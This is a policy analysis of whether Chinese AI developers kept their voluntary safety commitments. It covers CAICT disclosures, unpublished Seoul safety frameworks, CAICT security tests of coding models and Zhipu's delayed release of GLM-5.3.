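Singer had written ten days earlier that more Chinese companies might join in Paris and publish safety frameworks alongside Western ones. The number of Chinese signatories rose from one to three, but DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent did not join. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the Seoul pledge, showed no additions after 7 February 2025 when last checked in June 2026. Meanwhile, five more Chinese companies signed the July 2025 version of the domestic pledge.

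Zhang and colleagues found that eight of the 20 Seoul signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published the frameworks they promised.

The count of eight failures relies on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. As of December 2025, it included 12 published frameworks. Six companies had published none: Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, France's Mistral, the American start-up Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. The other two were borderline. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. Accepting one or both would reduce the failures to seven or six. Either way, all three Chinese companies failed, compared with at most five of the other 17.

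The newest evidence on Zhipu (now Z.ai) is the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, which uses evidence up to 3 June and lists both Zhipu's and Mistral's frameworks as unpublished. The institute's earlier sheet, *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), listed Zhipu's as published, but METR's list contradicts this and the institute has since changed its entry. The index doesn't cover MiniMax or 01.AI, so the latest evidence on those two is METR's list from December 2025. Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI could have published a framework since then.

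Zhipu's silence is odd because its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a much more drastic measure, a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. No leader of the other eight companies in the index signed it.

Western companies also missed the deadline. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, in Journal of Cyber Policy, describes a watchdog group's review from around the time of the Paris summit. The review found that ten of the original 16 signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Both companies have since published frameworks.

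*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low marks. Many commitments were so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. Still, the frameworks give outsiders something specific to criticise. If Zhipu's next model gave real help with a biological weapon, Zhipu's Seoul promise to stop would apply in principle, but nobody outside the company could point to a threshold that the model had crossed.

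## What signatories have disclosed and whether they kept their word

CAICT asked signatories of the Chinese pledge to send details of their safety work by 15 March 2025, less than three months after the announcement. According to Concordia AI, CAICT asked how the companies organised their safety teams and which datasets they used in safety tests, and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. CAICT planned to compile the answers into best practices for the industry, which would not establish whether any signatory had broken its commitments.

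Concordia AI took the request as a sign of "serious implementation intentions". That was a fair judgement of CAICT, but the companies hadn't yet answered, so it was too early to judge their intentions.

### What the companies told CAICT

The answers appeared in July 2025 on a website run by CAICT and the AIIA. According to CAICT's January 2026 report, 18 companies had disclosed something and the site listed 43 practices. The practices fall under the six commitments and cover topics such as team structure, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response.

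That is about seven practices per commitment for 18 companies. Concordia AI describes them as brief summaries of common practices, without detailed insight into any one company. A reader could learn that signatories commonly use a certain red-teaming method, for example, but not whether DeepSeek uses it. CAICT was more positive, writing in its July 2025 announcement that foreign experts at the Shanghai conference had highly praised the results of the voluntary commitments.

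CAICT's report doesn't name the 18 companies. By then the pledge had 22 signatories, including five that joined in 2025. If all 18 companies were signatories, at least 13 of the 17 original signatories disclosed something.

CAICT gives some better evidence elsewhere in the January 2026 report, where it names companies. China Mobile issued an internal guide to AI security risks in its infrastructure and services. iFlytek audited the code of its model training platform and ran penetration tests on it to find flaws such as unauthorised access. A Tencent laboratory built a tool that scans 30 kinds of AI component for vulnerabilities. China Mobile's guide fits the commitment on risk management, and the other two examples fit the one on infrastructure.

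CAICT chose these examples to illustrate good practice, alongside others from Google and Microsoft. It doesn't attribute them to the pledge or say whether the signatories were doing these things before they signed. It also thanks Tencent and China Mobile for helping with the report, so some of the information probably came from those companies.

Signatories can publish more on their own sites, but not necessarily in more detail. ZTE's *AI for All Safely, Securely and Trustworthy*, for example, lists risk-based controls, staff training and a unified governance framework among the company's principles. These could describe either a serious safety programme or a modest one.

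Signatories do not appear to have made a second round of disclosures by December 2026, and CAICT does not appear to have published any check of the first round.

### Did DeepSeek skip a second round?

The five companies that joined in 2025 were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None of them is a leading developer of large general-purpose models, so the absence of a leading developer would matter more than the addition of these five.

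In AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), Elmgren, Singer and Guest treated the July 2025 Framework as a second round of commitments and wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from it. If DeepSeek had signed in December and then refused to sign a slightly stronger text seven months later, that would be a bad sign for the pledge.

The documents don't support this reading. The Framework, as CAICT published it, has no signatures from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei or any other company. According to the preamble, the members of CnAISDA launched it, and CnAISDA's founding members are universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks. CAICT then promised to work with the "signatory companies" (签署企业) to put the Framework into practice. That phrase most naturally means the companies that had signed the December 2024 text, including DeepSeek.

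It is more accurate to call the five new companies late signatories of the December 2024 Commitments than signatories of the Framework. Concordia AI lists them among the changes in the updated version, which might suggest that they signed the Framework, but its evidence is the website, which showed them joining the original 17. CAICT's January 2026 report gives the total of 22 for the Commitments and mentions the Framework separately, with no count.

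The Framework is more than a work plan, because it contains seven full promises, which the preamble describes as a "code of conduct". There seems to be no record of which companies have accepted the new wording, so there is no good evidence that DeepSeek either refused the Framework or agreed to the additions. CAICT counted 18 companies that disclosed their practices, but its count doesn't show whether DeepSeek was one of them.

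The mistake about DeepSeek doesn't affect the authors' broader point, that the real indicator of Chinese developers' concern about safety is whether they comply.

### CAICT's tests of signatories' models

CAICT's model tests are more informative about compliance than its website, and less flattering. In November 2025, CAICT published the full results of a security evaluation of 15 open-source coding models from three signatories. The tests took place in July 2025 and covered nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI.

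CAICT built its coding tests from fragments of real open-source projects, which it turned into malicious requests using 13 attack methods. CAICT says the test set has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages. The tasks were writing code from a description, rewriting existing code and explaining code. CAICT checked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as help with malware.

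The results, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports them, were poor:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Non-experts ask for attack code | Working code in 32.7% of attempts |
| Outputs that could do real harm without any changes | 9.5% |
| Advanced prompt attacks | Models refused less than 40% of the time |
| Requests to rewrite code maliciously | Models resisted 53.7% of the time |

CAICT rated one model's risk as "controllable", three models' as low, nine as medium and two as high. It did not say which model received which rating, so outsiders can't tell whether the two high-risk models came from Alibaba, Zhipu or DeepSeek.

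Only four of the 15 models were rated below medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been rated medium or high. Zhipu or DeepSeek could have had all its models rated below medium risk, but not both, since they had six models between them.

The results suggest that whatever testing the three companies did was not enough to stop their coding models from helping amateur attackers fairly often. They don't prove that any company broke the second commitment, which sets no passing standard.

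Anonymity may help CAICT persuade companies to take part in its tests, but that is a weaker reason for it when the models are open-source, because anyone can download and test them without the developer's help. CAICT has named a model at least once, when its joint test with Ant Group found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 involved sensitive categories. CAICT called this a new type of content security risk. Yet when it found that another model's harmful output rose by 200% under attack, it identified the model only as a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025.

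The tests have also covered a fairly narrow range of risks. Concordia AI judged that the results published in 2025 were narrower than the original 2024 framework, even counting the coding tests. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding noted that CAICT was the only one of three Chinese organisations to update its safety benchmark regularly, but that the scope seemed to be shrinking because a May 2025 update covered only hallucination. Ding withdrew that criticism after finding the coding tests.

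The first tests announced under the broader AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 of February 2026 cover current products, including coding models, agents, smartphones and development platforms. CAICT's priorities may explain why these came before tests of the new frontier risks. In a November 2025 report, it ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the harm, though very severe, was unlikely in the near term.

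For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models, with testing planned for June and July and certificates to follow. A certificate would at least attach a company's name to a result. But a company that expects a bad result can choose not to register, so a list of certificates would be little evidence about the models missing from it.

### Zhipu and the release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu is the best single signatory to check, because in August 2026 it had to decide what to do with an open-weight model that was unusually good at hacking. It announced the model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. Zhipu writes in the model card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training.

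*不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026) gives the company's figures for GLM-5.3. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, where a model must also show that a flaw can be exploited, it scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety and security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu released the weights on 28 August.

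**Testing before release.** In IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), Zhipu says it spent two additional weeks on comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's cyber capability. The delay is good evidence that Zhipu took the second commitment seriously for this model. Zhipu also went beyond the commitment's text, which doesn't list hacking among its testing priorities. But the article gives only the length of the evaluation, not its methods, its results or any changes to the model.

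Zhipu also publicised a large red-teaming exercise on other people's software. Since releasing GLM-5.2, it had worked with more than ten security teams, among them teams from Tsinghua University, Tencent and Qi An-Xin. They found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity, and began reporting them to China's national vulnerability databases. This work is useful, but it doesn't show how GLM-5.3 responds when criminals ask it for help.

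The first commitment concerns managing risk. Zhipu's delay shows that someone at the company could postpone a release on safety grounds, but it doesn't show whether that was the safety team or the chief executive.

There is less evidence that Zhipu set a risk baseline. It announced a two-week delay and released the weights exactly two weeks later. Zhipu might have waited longer if the tests had gone badly, but outsiders could check only the date, whereas a public baseline would have tied the release to a test result. A baseline would normally appear in a safety framework, and Zhipu has not published the one it promised at Seoul.

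The open-source measures look weak. The licence allows anyone to run GLM-5.3 locally, retrain it and use it commercially. A security review is compulsory only for organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service to others. Revenue is a poor guide to who might misuse a model or let others misuse it. The rule would cover a few cloud giants, which already have large security departments, but not a small hosting company that never checks its customers.

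Zhipu didn't apply the two-week wait to its whole model family either. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that a sister model, GLM-5.3-Flash, came out together with its weights. A less capable model might not need the same delay, but a written baseline would let outsiders see how capable a model must be before Zhipu delays its weights.

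**Transparency.** Zhipu has disclosed some information under the fifth commitment, including its admission that cyber capability grew faster than expected, a risk the public ought to know about. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) lists Zhipu, OpenAI and xAI as the only three of seven companies that answered a safety survey for a July 2025 index. DeepSeek did not answer, and neither did Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta.

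Zhipu's claims about its models' capabilities are harder to take at face value. It placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight coding model, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software-engineering test. That result comes from one benchmark, and the US government is competing with China over AI. Still, CAISI named the model, so Zhipu can dispute the result and others can try to repeat it, neither of which is possible with CAICT's anonymous ratings.

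A smaller problem is that Zhipu had the sister model, GLM-5.3-Flash, tested anonymously under the name Ox Alpha before identifying it as its own. Users during that period couldn't have known that a signatory had made it, so they couldn't have looked up the company's safety measures. The Commitments don't specify whether an anonymous trial counts as a release.

Zhipu did reasonably well on testing, partly met its transparency commitment and was weak on open-source safeguards. It is unclear how much of this the pledge caused. Zhipu attributed the delay to the model's cyber capability, and a company that had signed nothing might also have delayed to protect its reputation. A better test would be to compare Zhipu with Moonshot, a non-signatory whose Kimi K3 scored the same as GLM-5.3 on a widely used capability index. If Moonshot took similar precautions, that would suggest the pledge made little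 difference.

### ByteDance, DeepSeek and the regulator

ByteDance set up a new safety department in 2026, which fits the first commitment's call for specialised teams. The few public details don't show whether the pledge prompted the move. Only ByteDance's cloud subsidiary signed the pledge, and the department could equally be a response to regulation or to the growth of the company's AI business.

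DeepSeek has reportedly evaluated its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. If so, it may have done more testing than the second commitment asks for, but outsiders cannot learn from it. An index based on public documents would probably wrongly rank DeepSeek below a company that publishes a polished list of principles and tests very little.

Regulation, rather than the commitments, may well explain much of what signatories do. In July 2026 the CAC reported on the first phase of a campaign against AI abuses, in a report reproduced by the law firm Merits & Tree (2026). The campaign targeted unregistered models, weak content filters, data poisoning and missing labels on AI-generated material. Officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products.

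The CAC then listed what companies had done. DeepSeek had built anomaly detection into its data collection and processing, MiniMax was blocking people who tried to use its models to write viruses or phishing software, and Zhipu had built a moderation model that handles several kinds of media. DeepSeek's measure is close to what the third commitment requires against data poisoning, and a CAICT website could list it as an example of implementing the pledge. The CAC instead presented it as a company meeting its responsibilities during an enforcement campaign. DeepSeek might have taken the step anyway, but the CAC, unlike the AIIA, could punish it for doing nothing.
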